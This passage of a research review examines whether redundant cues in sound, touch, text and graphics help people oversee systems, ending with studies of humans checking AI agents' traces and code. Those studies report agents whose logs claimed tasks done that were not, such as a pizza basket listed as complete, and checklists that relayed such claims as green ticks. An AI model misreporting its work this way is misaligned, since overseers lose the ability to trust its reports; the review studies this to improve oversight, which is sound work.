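The tone, the vibration and the two together all made the cadets faster and reduced their workload. The tone, with or without the vibration, also significantly reduced misses and false alarms, but the vibration alone did not. With both cues, the cadets were about as fast as with the vibration and about as accurate as with the tone. Hancock and colleagues present this as combining the advantages of each cue, and the cadets preferred having both.

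However, the three cued conditions did not differ significantly from one another. Responses to the combined cues were a hundredth of a second faster than responses to vibration alone, a smaller gain than expected from a race between two channels with unrelated delays. The evidence on accuracy is less settled, because the analysis appears from the published statistics to have treated each cadet's four sessions as if they came from four different people. This tends to hide small differences, so the study could have missed a modest redundancy gain in accuracy.

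The cues were also always right, so a cadet who clicked on whichever screen the cue indicated, without looking for the target, would never have made a mistake. An overseer can't rely on her wristband this way if the monitoring software sometimes marks a permitted action as "outside".

*Baseline and Multimodal UAV GCS Interface Design* (Giang, Masnavi and colleagues, 2011) describes two experiments by Calhoun and colleagues in which participants flew a simulated drone by hand while responding to alerts. In the first, from 2003, adding a vibration on one wrist to warnings that already had a visual signal and a sound neither helped nor hindered participants. They responded faster to requests for information when a vibration replaced the sound, but those requests made both wrists vibrate, so the advantage may have come from the stronger vibration or from removing the sound.

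In the second experiment, from 2004, critical alerts came with either an extra sound or a vibration on both wrists. Participants performed better with either than with the baseline alerts, and the sound was as effective as the vibration even when they had other things to listen to. Alerts in every condition, including the baseline, included a short klaxon, so no condition used vibration alone. The experiment therefore supports using touch as a substitute for sound, but it does not measure what redundant signals add to touch alone.

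The take-off experiment gives little reason to add a third channel to an alarm that already combines two effective ones. Across the four levels of workload, participants responded correctly to 87 of 88 alarms with sound and vibration, the best pair, compared with 85 with sight, sound and vibration, and 83 with sound alone. Cun and colleagues still rate the three-channel alarm best overall because it produced the fastest responses under low workload and the highest user ratings.

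### Annoyance, distraction and over-reliance

An overseer may wear a device for a whole shift, so its side effects matter as well as its effect on detection. In the pilot study by Donmez and colleagues at MIT, 13 people, most of them members of the laboratory, supervised four simulated drones. The analysis used data from 12 participants. A wristband vibrated when a drone drifted off course, and an inflatable vest squeezed the participant when one fell behind schedule. The screens showed both problems too. Participants also had to listen for a particular word in radio chatter.

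The experiment compared two ways of using touch. In the continuous version, the wristband buzzed throughout and became more insistent as a drone drifted further, and the vest stayed inflated until the participant dealt with the late drone. In the threshold version, the wristband buzzed once when the drift passed 10 degrees, and the vest inflated for 2 seconds. Participants corrected drift 2.46 seconds faster with the continuous version, but dealt with lateness 1.74 seconds faster with the threshold version. Donmez and colleagues conclude that continuous feedback suits problems that develop gradually, and brief alerts suit events that happen at a particular moment. This is plausible, but drift and lateness were signalled by different devices, so the device may explain part of the difference.

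Participants responded faster on average with the wristband that buzzed continually, but most preferred the one that buzzed only at the threshold, and some thought the continual buzzing slowed them down. A designer who relied on their opinions would have chosen the slower alert. But people may stop using a device that annoys them, and sessions of 70 to 80 minutes are too short to show whether they would.

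Every participant received some form of vibration or pressure, so the study can't show whether adding touch improved on the screens alone. Participants missed only one of 184 problems, but they might have done nearly as well without the devices. Some described waiting for a vibration and only then looking at the screen to confirm it, which led Donmez and colleagues to warn of over-reliance. The analysis excluded as outliers five responses to lateness that took between 34 and 42 seconds. In at least some of those cases, the vest may not have inflated properly or the participant may not have felt it well, but the late drone was still visible on the screen. A few cases prove little, but they are what one would expect if people had stopped watching the screen and relied on the vest to alert them.

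De Barros and Lindeman, in *Performance Effects of Multi-sensory Displays in Virtual Teleoperation Environments*, tested adding more channels to a display that already used touch. Eighteen students steered a simulated search-and-rescue robot through a cluttered building, looking for red spheres. All three versions of the display had a visual display and a belt that vibrated more strongly as the robot neared an obstacle. The second added the sound of the engine and of collisions. The third kept those sounds and added a ring of dots that duplicated the belt's signal and a speedometer that duplicated the engine sound.

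Average collisions fell from 17.1 to 12.8 with the sounds, and were 14.7 with both the sounds and the extra visual copies. These raw averages did not differ significantly, but after adjustment for differences between participants, both enhanced versions produced fewer collisions per distance travelled than the original. The visual copies therefore brought no further improvement.

The students tended to find the version with sound harder to use and more rushed than the original, but also more comfortable and more helpful for understanding the surroundings. With the visual copies, they tended to feel that they had performed worse than with the original display, even though they collided less often. Some of these differences were only trends, and a separate test of mental load found no significant change. The students' comments suggest that they were uncomfortable because the speedometer distracted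 them when they could already hear the engine. De Barros and Lindeman argue that the copies gave people more places to look but no new information.

The experiment suggests that the order in which a designer adds channels matters. A vibration may reach someone who is not looking at the screen, but a picture of the vibration gives her one more thing to look at. The experiment does not show what touch added, because every version included the belt and driving a robot is more demanding than supervising one.

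### How much a vibration can carry

Touch works best for simple messages. In the cockpit experiment, a vibration on the inner wrist meant one kind of mode change and one on the outer wrist meant another. Sarter reports that instructors misread only 7 of 168 signals, or about 4%. Errors increase quickly with more locations. Gilliland and Schlegel (1994), in *Tactile Stimulation of the Human Head for Information Display*, tapped people on the head at different points. People detected every tap, but they identified its location correctly 93% of the time with 6 possible points and only 47% of the time with 12.

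Differences in strength can be just as hard to read. The MIT vest inflated four, six or eight air bladders according to the importance of the drone's target, but most participants could not tell these levels apart. Wang and colleagues first tried vibrations that swept across the vest, which worked for one approaching vehicle but confused people when there were several, so they switched to vibrations at single points. For the overseer of the job-application agent, a wristband could probably distinguish "outside the task" from "needs approval", but a dozen different vibrations, one for each folder, would be too hard to tell apart.

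A person can also miss the vibration itself. Pilots sometimes failed to notice it when using the arm with the device on it, according to Ohio State University, and vibration from the aircraft could mask it. An overseer who types all day might likewise miss a wristband's vibration.

People can miss a clear change in a vibration when other vibrations occur at the same moment. Lu and Sarter studied this effect, a tactile form of change blindness, in *Tactile Change Blindness in an Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control Task*. Twenty students monitored nine simulated drone feeds. In the tactile trials, one of the motors on the participant's back pulsed for 8.5 seconds, and in many of these trials the pulses became stronger partway through. Sometimes several or all of the motors vibrated briefly at the moment of the change.

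Without a burst, participants detected 85% of the changes when detecting them was their only task and 96% when they were also searching the video for soldiers and tanks. When a burst coincided with the change, detection fell to 48% if all the motors vibrated and 52% if only some did. The bursts did not significantly affect how often participants correctly reported that nothing had changed, so the lower detection rate reflects a loss of sensitivity and not only a greater reluctance to report changes.

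This is a particular problem for the kind of continuous feedback that worked well for drifting drones, because the wearer has to notice a change in an ongoing vibration. A wristband that vibrates only when something goes wrong avoids this problem, although a burst from another source could still mask its first buzz.

The bursts hid about half of the changes in vibration but had no effect on how well participants noticed changes in the brightness of a video feed, which is encouraging for redundancy. The evidence that touch withstands visual interruptions is weaker. Those interruptions did not impair the detection of vibrations, but they did not impair the detection of brightness changes either, so they may have been too mild. The brightness changes also filled a whole feed, and a smaller change, such as a single new line in a text log, might be easier to miss.

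## Does adding sound or speech help, and when does it make monitoring worse?

Sound can reach someone who isn't looking at the screen, and speech can also tell them what has happened. Adding sound to a visual display generally helps people notice warnings and work out where something is. The results for longer messages are mixed. In some experiments, people did worse on their other work when the display had sound than when it was only visual.

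### Alerts and longer messages

In *Auditory-Visual Redundancy in Vehicle Control Interruptions*, Wickens, Prinet and colleagues (2011) drew on 29 studies in which people controlled a simulated vehicle and had to deal with interruptions. One analysis compared interruptions that people heard with ones they saw. The other compared interruptions that people both heard and saw with ones that used only one sense.

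People handled an interruption better when they heard it than when they saw it, but they generally did not control the vehicle any better. Presenting the interruption in both sight and sound helped when it was an alert or when they had to locate something. With verbal messages, using both made people more accurate but slower to respond. People handled interruptions worse when the extra visual display was some distance from the one they used to steer.

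A second channel may affect alerts and messages differently because a person can stop attending to them at different points. An overseer can react to an alert as soon as she notices either signal, but she may wait to act on a message until she has both heard and read it. In the earlier example, where each channel took her either 1 or 3 seconds, acting on whichever came first cut her average from 2 seconds to 1.5. If she waits for both, she takes 1 second only when both are fast, which happens a quarter of the time, and her average rises to 2.5 seconds.

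This explanation fits the results, but another is possible. People may take more care when they have two versions of a message, which would make them slower and more accurate.

In *Supporting Interruption Management and Multimodal Interface Design*, Lu, Wickens and colleagues (2013) followed this work with three meta-analyses of how the modality of an interruption affects performance. *Effect of Redundant Haptic Information on Task Performance during Visuo-Tactile Task Interruption* reports that Lu and colleagues found redundant sound increased "accuracy as well as reaction time". Literally, this means people became more accurate but slower, as they did with verbal messages in the 2011 analysis. But the phrase could also loosely mean that reaction times improved, so the evidence that redundancy makes people more accurate is firmer than the evidence about speed.

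Most individual studies of warnings favour using more than one sense. Morey and colleagues cite an experiment in which pilots responded faster to missile warnings when more channels delivered them. Helleberg and Wickens cite three studies of car displays that together support a benefit over using one sense alone. However, a review of applied research for NASA calls the results for car displays inconsistent.

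### Monitoring a patient by eye and ear

The clearest case of redundancy doing harm comes from a simulation of patient monitoring. Hospital equipment relies heavily on alarms, but according to Seagull (2001), in *Problems With Auditory Alarms in Anesthesia and Tests of a Proposed Solution*, many of them go off when nothing is wrong, interrupt and stress the staff, and give little information, and some sound exactly like others. Seagull proposed instead an auditory display in which changes in a sound represent changes in the patient's condition, so that staff could follow the patient while looking at something else.

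Seagull, Wickens and Loeb (2001), in *When is less more?*, compared visual, auditory and combined displays of a patient's vital signs. Participants monitored six vital signs and reported any that moved outside the normal range. At the same time, they used a hand control to correct the movements of a cursor, a task that stood in for the visual demands of direct patient care. Seagull had first run a pilot study to find sound settings that would convey the same information as the visual display, a step that most applied studies skip.

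Participants detected problems about as quickly with both displays as with the visual display alone, and more slowly with sound alone. Their tracking suffered least when they only heard the vital signs and most when they both saw and heard them. Adding sound to the visual display therefore made tracking harder without measurably improving monitoring, which Seagull and colleagues describe as a negative redundancy gain.

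Eye-movement recordings show that participants scanned the screen less with both displays than with the visual display alone, so the sound saved them some looking. The saving in time is less certain, because they may have made fewer but longer glances. The recordings don't support the idea that participants tracked badly with both displays because they spent more time looking away from the cursor. The sound itself can't explain the bad tracking either, because participants tracked best with sound alone.

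A simple explanation is that listening and looking each interfere with tracking, and participants with both displays had most of the interference from each. Suppose that listening for changes in six vital signs adds 4 units of tracking error and looking for them adds 6. If participants with both displays look a third less than those with only the visual one, listening adds 4 units and looking adds 4, for a total of 8. These invented figures give the same order as the experiment, in which tracking was best with sound alone, worse with the visual display alone, and worst with both. Adding sound to the visual display would improve tracking only if it removed more than two-thirds of the error caused by looking.

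Combining the two displays may also have been an extra task. Participants reported difficulty reconciling what they saw with what they heard. The eye movements can't show how much each explanation contributed.

The participants had no medical training, and an experienced anaesthetist might divide her attention better. They also saw the tracking task and the vital signs on the same screen, so glancing between them took little effort. Sound could help more when the patient monitor is behind the anaesthetist, provided she trusts the sound enough not to turn round. If she still turns to check, she has to both listen and make the longer glance. This may be why Wickens and colleagues found that redundancy did harm when the visual displays were far apart.

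Suppose the company in the running example gave its overseer a chart of how many files the agent has opened, along with a hum that rises in pitch as that number grows. If she behaved like Seagull's participants, she would catch problems no faster than with the chart alone, and she would read the job applications less well. A study that measured only how quickly she caught problems would not show that the hum made her reading worse.

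### Spoken and written instructions to pilots

Speech can convey more than a hum or a tone can, such as a whole instruction. Helleberg and Wickens compared instructions given as speech, text or both, using 15 flight instructors in a simulator. Each flew seven flights of about 25 minutes. At each waypoint, a simulated air traffic controller sent an instruction with two to six items, such as a heading, an altitude or a radio frequency. The instructors read it back aloud and carried it out. Meanwhile, they had to watch for other aircraft through the windscreen and call out when they saw one.

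When instructions came only as speech, instructors could take notes on a clipboard, except on the final flight. A head-mounted device recorded where they looked on three of the flights, one in each format.

| Measure | Speech with notes | Text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in reading back the instruction | 10% | 3% | 4% |
| Average time to spot another aircraft (seconds) | 38 | 30 | 34 |
| Share of time looking at the instruments | 56% | 60% | 60% |
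| Share of time looking outside | 19% | 22% | 22% |
| Share of time looking at the clipboard or text | 14% | 11% | 11% |

Text alone gave the best results overall. Instructors kept to their heading and altitude more accurately with text alone than with speech alone or with both together. They read back instructions about as accurately with both as with text alone, and much less accurately with speech alone. They took 4 seconds longer to spot other aircraft with both than with text alone, but each average is uncertain by about 2 seconds, so the difference could be due to chance. They spotted about 79% of the aircraft with every format.

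In this experiment, instructors looked outside the cockpit slightly less with speech than with a text display, because they had to write the speech down. Designers had worried that text would have this effect. The instructors' glances at the clipboard averaged 2.1 seconds, compared with 1.3 seconds for the text display. On the final flight, when they had speech but no clipboard, they made errors in 20% of what they read back. Speech therefore lets people keep looking elsewhere only if the message is short enough to remember.

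Surprisingly, instructors who had both speech and text spent as much time looking at the text as when they had no speech, although they could have listened while looking outside and glanced down only to check the longer instructions. A text copy can draw a person's eyes even when she has already heard the message. In all three formats, longer instructions took more of the instructors' visual attention, which reduced the time they spent looking outside but hardly changed the time they spent on the instruments. Helleberg and Wickens suggest that instructors did not want to rely on memory, which seems sensible given how many errors they made without notes.

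Instructors flew less accurately with text and speech together than with text alone, even though they divided their gaze in the same way. Helleberg and Wickens attribute this to auditory pre-emption, the tendency of a sudden sound to pull attention away from a visual task already under way. They cite an analysis of 107 reported incidents in which an interruption diverted a flight crew's attention. In 68 of them, the crew turned to communication, and crews typically failed to go back to what they had been doing.

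However, every instruction in the experiment began with a beep, even those that came only as text, so the beep can't explain why instructors flew worse with text and speech together. The speech is a more likely cause. The best format also combined sound and text. The beep announced each message and the text conveyed it, so the two channels were complementary rather than redundant.

The combined format may have been at a disadvantage because the instructors were less familiar with it. They practised with speech and with text before the experiment, but the experimenters only described the combination to them. Helleberg and Wickens accept that people might benefit from having both formats if they learned when to use each. For example, an instructor might learn to listen to a two-item instruction and read a six-item one.

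### Responding to the light and missing the tone

People sometimes respond to only one of two simultaneous signals. In 1974, the psychologist Colavita asked people to press one key for a light and another for a tone. On a few trials, both came on together without warning. Participants usually responded as if only the light had appeared, and often said they had not noticed the tone. This happened even when the tone seemed twice as intense as the light. Psychologists call this the Colavita effect.

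These early experiments were small, typically with ten participants and five paired trials each. *Vision dominates audition in adults but not children*, by Hirst, Cragg and Allen, combined 70 later experiments from 14 studies to measure the effect. It compared how often people responded only to the visual signal with how often they responded only to the sound. Adults favoured vision by 0.76 standard deviations, close to a large effect. Children showed no reliable preference, but that evidence comes from only two studies. The size of the effect changed little with the strength or complexity of the signals, or with attempts to direct attention towards one sense.

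How often the effect occurs depends greatly on the instructions. Early experimenters told people to respond to the signal they recognised first, and people responded only to the light on 38% to 98% of trials that paired a light with a tone. Many may have noticed the tone too, since the instructions allowed only one response. When later experimenters asked people to press both keys for a pair, the figure fell to between 0.9% and 12.1%. The later figures are a better guide to how often people overlook a sound, and they suggest that most people notice both signals most of the time.

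An overseer with redundant channels can miss the tone without harm if she has seen the visual signal, because both indicate the same event. Missing the tone becomes a problem when the two signals mean different things. If the chart turns red because the agent has opened the payroll folder, and a tone at the same moment means that the agent is sending an email, she might deal with the first problem and never learn of the second. Missing the tone could also matter if it comes from an independent source, because she may not notice when it contradicts the chart.

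Sound is still worth including despite the preference for vision, because it can reach an overseer who is looking away from the chart. The preference can also reverse among people who are watching. In one study, adults followed a stream of pictures and sounds and had to detect when an item repeated an earlier one after other items had intervened. They favoured sound, probably because the intervening pictures interfered with their memory of the earlier one. An overseer following a fast-moving log faces a similar difficulty.

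Hirst and colleagues also found that people responded more slowly to paired signals than to single ones. A visual signal slowed responses to a sound by 0.57 standard deviations. A sound slowed responses to a visual signal by 0.43 standard deviations, excluding two unusual experiments. This second delay was clear when pairs made up about a fifth of trials, but not when they made up a third or more.

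These delays seem to conflict with the experiments in which people responded faster to a tone and an asterisk together than to either alone. The results probably differ because those participants pressed the same button for every signal, while most people in the Colavita experiments had to choose between keys, which takes longer when two signals require different responses. An overseer should therefore gain more from redundant alerts if they all require the same first action, such as pausing the agent. If she has to work out which combination of signals she received before she can act, the extra channel may slow her down.

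### Busy eyes, timing and the freedom to ignore a copy

Sound is most useful to people who are already using their eyes for something else. In *Effect of task interruption on the situation awareness of air traffic controllers*, participants were interrupted during a simulated air traffic control task. Situation awareness was worst, at about 50 points, when both the task and the interruption were visual. Scores were higher when one was visual and the other auditory, reaching about 75 in the better of the two arrangements. This supports moving an alert from sight to sound, but it doesn't show that the overseer needs to keep the visual version, because the experiment did not include an interruption that people both saw and heard.

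This finding is in tension with auditory pre-emption. A sound does not compete for a person's eyes, but it can take her attention at a bad moment. Colcombe found that sounds in an automated alerting system drew people quickly to the problem, but they did worse on the task they were already doing. Alerting systems with more false alarms also led to less accurate tracking and poorer working memory. Showing how likely each alert was to be genuine did not eliminate this decline.

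These findings support using sound for events that justify an interruption. Whether an event does depends on its urgency and the reliability of the alerts. At the 5% false-alarm rate in the earlier example, a tone would needlessly interrupt the overseer's reading about 50 times. If a chart turned red instead, she could finish reading an application before checking the chart.

The timing of the two signals may also matter. In *When auditory and visual signal processing conflict*, Guastello, Reiter and colleagues note that when a sound and a visual signal arrive about 300 milliseconds apart, people often miss one of them. They attribute this to a bottleneck in a brain circuit involved in working memory and control. The overseer needs only one signal if both report the same event, but could miss an event if they report separate ones, so designers should avoid sending unrelated alerts in quick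 succession.

Longer messages raise a different timing problem, because people rarely read and listen at the same speed. Someone given both versions at once may finish reading while the voice is still on the second item, or lose her place in the speech while she reads. A short tone followed by text avoids this and lets her finish a sentence before she turns to the message. Helleberg and Wickens's best format worked this way, but they did not vary the delay between the tone and the text, so their experiment can't show whether the sequence itself made the format better.

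The overseer also needs to be able to ignore the version she isn't using. In the simulated cockpit, text stayed on the screen until the instructor wanted it, but speech began whether she was ready or not. Even a copy that people are free to ignore can take up their attention if they don't trust themselves to ignore it. The instructors, for example, read what they had just heard. The same experiments suggest a sensible arrangement for the job-application agent. A short tone could signal that the agent has opened the payroll folder, the log could give the details, and a voice could read the entry aloud only if the overseer asks for it. However, all the evidence for this arrangement comes from pilots and students, and someone who checks an agent at a desk for hours may respond to a voice quite differently from someone who flies a simulator for 25 minutes.

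## Do text and graphics together help people check AI systems?

People usually oversee an AI agent on a screen that shows a text log of the agent's actions and perhaps screenshots, a diagram or a chart. Adding graphics to the text won't alert an overseer who is looking away, but it might help her understand what is in front of her. In recent studies, better-organised screens helped people find information faster, but there is little sign that they helped people catch more of an agent's mistakes. Most of these studies changed the information on the screen as well as its presentation, so they don't test redundancy.

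### Errors in a long record

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an interface for overseeing an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. The interface displays a trace, a record of what the agent planned and did. The text lists each action and the reason for it, and summarizes each group of actions. Next to the text, the interface shows a live view of the agent's browser, along with screenshots from earlier in the run. Clicking an icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot.

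In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company had the agent carry out three tasks at once. It had to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping basket, list a recipe site's tuna appetisers, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again, but the final result was still wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer.

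In the failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed all three items in the basket, and the participant read and believed it, but the browser showed only two. The shop's web page was closer to an independent source than the log was, and the participant could have checked the log against it on the same screen but did not. This is a single case, but it shows that people don't always compare two sources placed side by side.

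Most participants found the trace long-winded and repetitive. Several focused on the final answer, or looked at the trace only if something in the answer seemed unlikely. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. Four participants preferred the visual parts of the interface and one preferred the text, but the study did not compare how many errors people found with each.

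### A flowchart, a short text and a checklist

In the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three shorter summaries of the trace:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as linked boxes.
- The citation summary explained the answer in a few sentences, with underlined phrases.
- The specification listed the task's requirements, ticked or unticked, and the assumptions behind the answer (for example, that the family would not bring guests).

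Clicking any summary opened screenshots with the relevant parts highlighted, and the full trace remained available. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether the agent's answers were correct. With each summary, they saw one right answer and two wrong ones.

| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
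| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 |

These results don't show that diagrams are ineffective, because the flowchart, the most graphical summary, also lacked the list of requirements and assumptions. Each summary had its own set of tasks, so some of the differences may come from how hard the tasks were. People also spent over two minutes longer with the specification than with the other summaries and went back to the full trace more often, which may have helped them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest adding the assumptions to a flowchart, which would help separate the effect of the drawing from that of its content.

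Many participants who accepted a wrong answer said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes the process easy to follow but can hide a mistake within a step. A diagram of the job-application agent's work might show "open folder", "read applications" and "write shortlist" in a sensible order even if the agent had opened last year's folder.

On average, participants liked the full trace least. But the eight who ranked the displays by how well they supported checking put it first, because of its detail.

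### Faster and more confident, but not more accurate

For the third study, the researchers combined the most useful features into a redesigned interface. It kept the trace and added a short summary, a list of assumptions, and a list of requirements, each marked with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Clicking a requirement took the user to the highlighted evidence in the text and screenshots.

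Twelve new participants each judged eight answers from an agent running on GPT-5, a leading model at the time. They used the original display for four answers and the redesigned one for the other four. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per answer. They rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Original | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|
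| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per answer (seconds) | 233 | 221 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer (seconds) | 271 | 230 |
| Confidence after catching a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The rise from 73% to 77% amounts to only two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages also imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display (a hit rate of 54%). They wrongly rejected two of the 24 right answers with the original display (a false-alarm rate of 8%) and none with the redesigned one. Participants caught errors about 40 seconds sooner with the redesigned display, but the study was small and the confidence interval for this difference includes zero.

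The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original display, participants were much less confident after accepting a wrong answer than after accepting a right one. An overseer could use that doubt to decide which answers to check again. With the redesigned display, the difference disappeared, and participants were, if anything, slightly more confident about the wrong answers. This comparison rests on only 11 missed errors with each display, so it needs repeating.

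Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may be part of the reason. They added the marks by hand, based on the agent's own account of what it had done. If the agent wrongly reported in its trace that it had met a requirement, the requirement still got a green tick. The tick repeated the agent's claim in another form, but a participant could easily have taken it for a separate confirmation. One participant complained that the tick made the system seem "100% confident".

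The study can't show how much the ticks contributed, because the redesign changed many things at once. It also doesn't test redundancy, since the requirements and assumptions added content that was missing from the original display or hard to find in it. Participants often checked the parts where an error would be obvious, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Many carried out the task themselves in the browser, which may have reduced the measured difference between the displays. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday use, so people might catch fewer errors there than in the study.

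### Finding facts and noticing faults

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to changing only the format. It compares the AgentGUI interface with the Hermes Dashboard, the standard viewer for the same agent. Both give access to the same categories of information. AgentGUI divides a run into several views, including a timeline, previews of the agent's files, and a feed that marks different kinds of action with different visual cues.

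Eight people answered questions about two long runs, one in each interface. In one run, the agent trained a program to classify medical images. In the other, it improved the instructions given to a model that answers medical questions. Each run had 14 or 15 questions, such as how long the agent had spent on each activity and which files it had produced.

Participants took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard (p = 0.023). They answered 93% of questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard (p = 0.031), although one score of 50% with the dashboard accounts for part of this difference. They also rated AgentGUI less mentally demanding and less frustrating.

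The gain was largest for questions about output files (74 seconds) and about how the agent had spent its time (59 seconds). We would expect the second gain if the timeline helped, since people can compare the lengths of bars more easily than they can subtract times in a log. But the file preview, which opens with one click, is an improvement in organisation and has little to do with graphics. Zhao and colleagues did not test removing only the timeline, so their experiment can't separate the effect of graphics from that of better organisation. They also did not compare text alone, graphics alone and both together.

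The task was to find facts, which is easier than noticing faults. Participants had a question to answer and knew from the quiz where to look. If the overseer's manager asks her which folders the job-application agent opened on Tuesday, a display like AgentGUI would probably help her answer sooner. If nobody asks, she first has to suspect that the folders are worth checking, and the experiment provides no evidence about whether the display would help with that.

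### Defects that pass the checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied people who had to notice faults for themselves. Thirty-six participants with at least basic Python programming skills used a coding agent to write six short functions. They had to run automatic checks on each function, and it had to pass before they could submit it. The researchers warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

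The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In another two, it had a silent defect, meaning it broke one of the requirements but still passed the checks. In the last two, it failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem. One silent defect was in a function that added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could expose this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should give a total of zero.

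Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix it, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly lower when they left the defect in place than when they fixed it (4.12 against 4.30 in the first half of the session, and 3.94 against 4.22 in the second).

Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants readily identified the visible failures, but they don't give a detection rate. A rate would be hard to interpret anyway, because participants could not move on until the code passed. They also don't give separate confidence figures for the visible failures or the correct code. Without a figure for correct code, we can't tell whether silent defects lowered participants' confidence. We can't calculate participants' sensitivity either, because the share of correct functions they wrongly suspected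 is missing.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than the compulsory checks, but in 23 of those they only did something general, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its work. In 35 tasks, they produced evidence that could expose the defect. They recognised what it meant in 30 of those and fixed the defect in 26. They fixed two more defects without such evidence. Participants therefore most often failed before they had any revealing evidence to interpret, and a clearer display of the existing results would not have helped at that stage.

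A failed check gives an overseer more information than another view of the same output would, because the software has run the code and found that its result differs from the correct one. A diagram of the refund function would be based on the same faulty code. It might make the missing subtraction easier to spot, but the overseer would still have to remember that refunds should be subtracted and notice that the diagram left this out.

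A passed check is much weaker evidence than a failed one. Correct code and silently defective code both passed, so the result could not help participants tell them apart. Showing it as a green tick, a chart and a sentence would not have helped. Similarly, if the job-application agent stays within its permitted folders but ranks applicants by the wrong criterion, every channel will look normal.

Asking the agent to review its own code is also a poor substitute for an independent check, because the agent may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the defect. Asking it to write tests can work, but only if the overseer knows what the tests cover. One participant noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether the code treated capital and small letters alike, tested that, and found the defect.

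A visible failure may also make people more careful for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people. Overall, participants caught almost the same share of silent defects before they had seen a visible failure (39%) as afterwards (40%), so the effect is uncertain.

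Detection seems to have depended heavily on the kind of defect and the participant's skill. Participants caught the refund error 75% of the time, but only 8% noticed that another function wrongly merged classes that ran back to back. Beginners caught 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The overall rate also rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first three solutions performed. They did extra checks about as often as before, but more of the checks exposed the defect. Practice and feedback may therefore help overseers in a way that extra views of the output would not, although the study had no group without feedback.

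### The same explanation in text, graphics and both

The best test of redundancy comes from research on explanations of AI advice. *Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making* (Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju, 2022) reports an online experiment in which 375 people each judged the credibility of four statements. Most participants also received an AI system's assessment with an explanation. The explanation gave the probability that the statement was true, the number of web articles for and against it, and the average credibility of the sources.

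Some participants read this explanation as text. Others saw its numbers in two bar charts and a pie chart, heard the text read aloud, or received the charts with either the written or the spoken version. The combined explanations contained the same information as the separate ones. Participants rated each statement from 1 to 100, and a rating counted as accurate if it fell in the correct quarter of the scale.

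| Explanation | Correct ratings |
|---|---|
| None | 34.1% |
| Graphics | 38.6% |
| Text | 47.2% |
| Text and graphics | 49.6% |
| Speech | 55.6% |
| Speech and graphics | 55.3% |

People did better with text and graphics than with graphics alone, but not significantly better than with text alone. The redundancy gain over text alone was 2.4 percentage points, based on about 245 ratings in each of those two groups. A rough calculation that treats every rating as independent gives a plausible range from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 11, so there may be a modest benefit or none. Adding graphics to speech made almost no difference.

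One result appears to favour combining text and graphics, but it is poor evidence that the graphics helped. For statements that were not credible, people given both did significantly better than people given no explanation, while people given text alone did not. However, the two effects were almost the same size, at 0.51 and 0.49 standard deviations.

The experiment meets most of the requirements for a fair test because it includes each form alone as well as the pair. The content differed slightly between forms, since the text named the credibility category while the charts conveyed it through a percentage. This may partly explain why graphics alone did badly. Each person also saw only one format, so the experiment can't show whether anyone did better with both than with whichever single form suited them best.

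The AI's assessment was always correct, which is a more serious problem for oversight. A participant who copied it every time would have scored 100%, so the scores largely measured how far people followed the advice. Overall accuracy rose from 35.5% on the first statement to 63.2% on the fourth, as people came to agree with the system. An overseer has to notice when the system is wrong, and a format that makes her more willing to agree could make this harder. Robbemond and colleagues cite an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which visual explanations increased people's trust in a classification system but could also lead them to accept its mistakes.

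Explanations can also help people find errors. Robbemond and colleagues cite work by Park and colleagues in which explanations helped people judge more accurately whether an AI had answered questions about images correctly. Text explanations were more informative in some cases and visual ones in others. This makes sense for images, because highlighting part of a picture can show where the system found its answer, which a sentence may not do. But when text and visual explanations convey different things, they are complementary rather than redundant.

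### Which form suits which overseer?

Asking people whether they prefer text or graphics may not help a designer who has to choose one. Robbemond and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Szymanski and colleagues in which participants used explanations to work out the reading time of a news article. The participants preferred graphics but did better with text. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) similarly warns that people may prefer a type of explanation even if it makes them more likely to misinterpret the AI.

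Text has not consistently had an advantage. In *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), it gave participants no advantage in understanding how an algorithm made decisions. They showed more understanding when they could discuss it with someone, perhaps because they could ask questions. Talking more may also have given them more chances to show what they understood.

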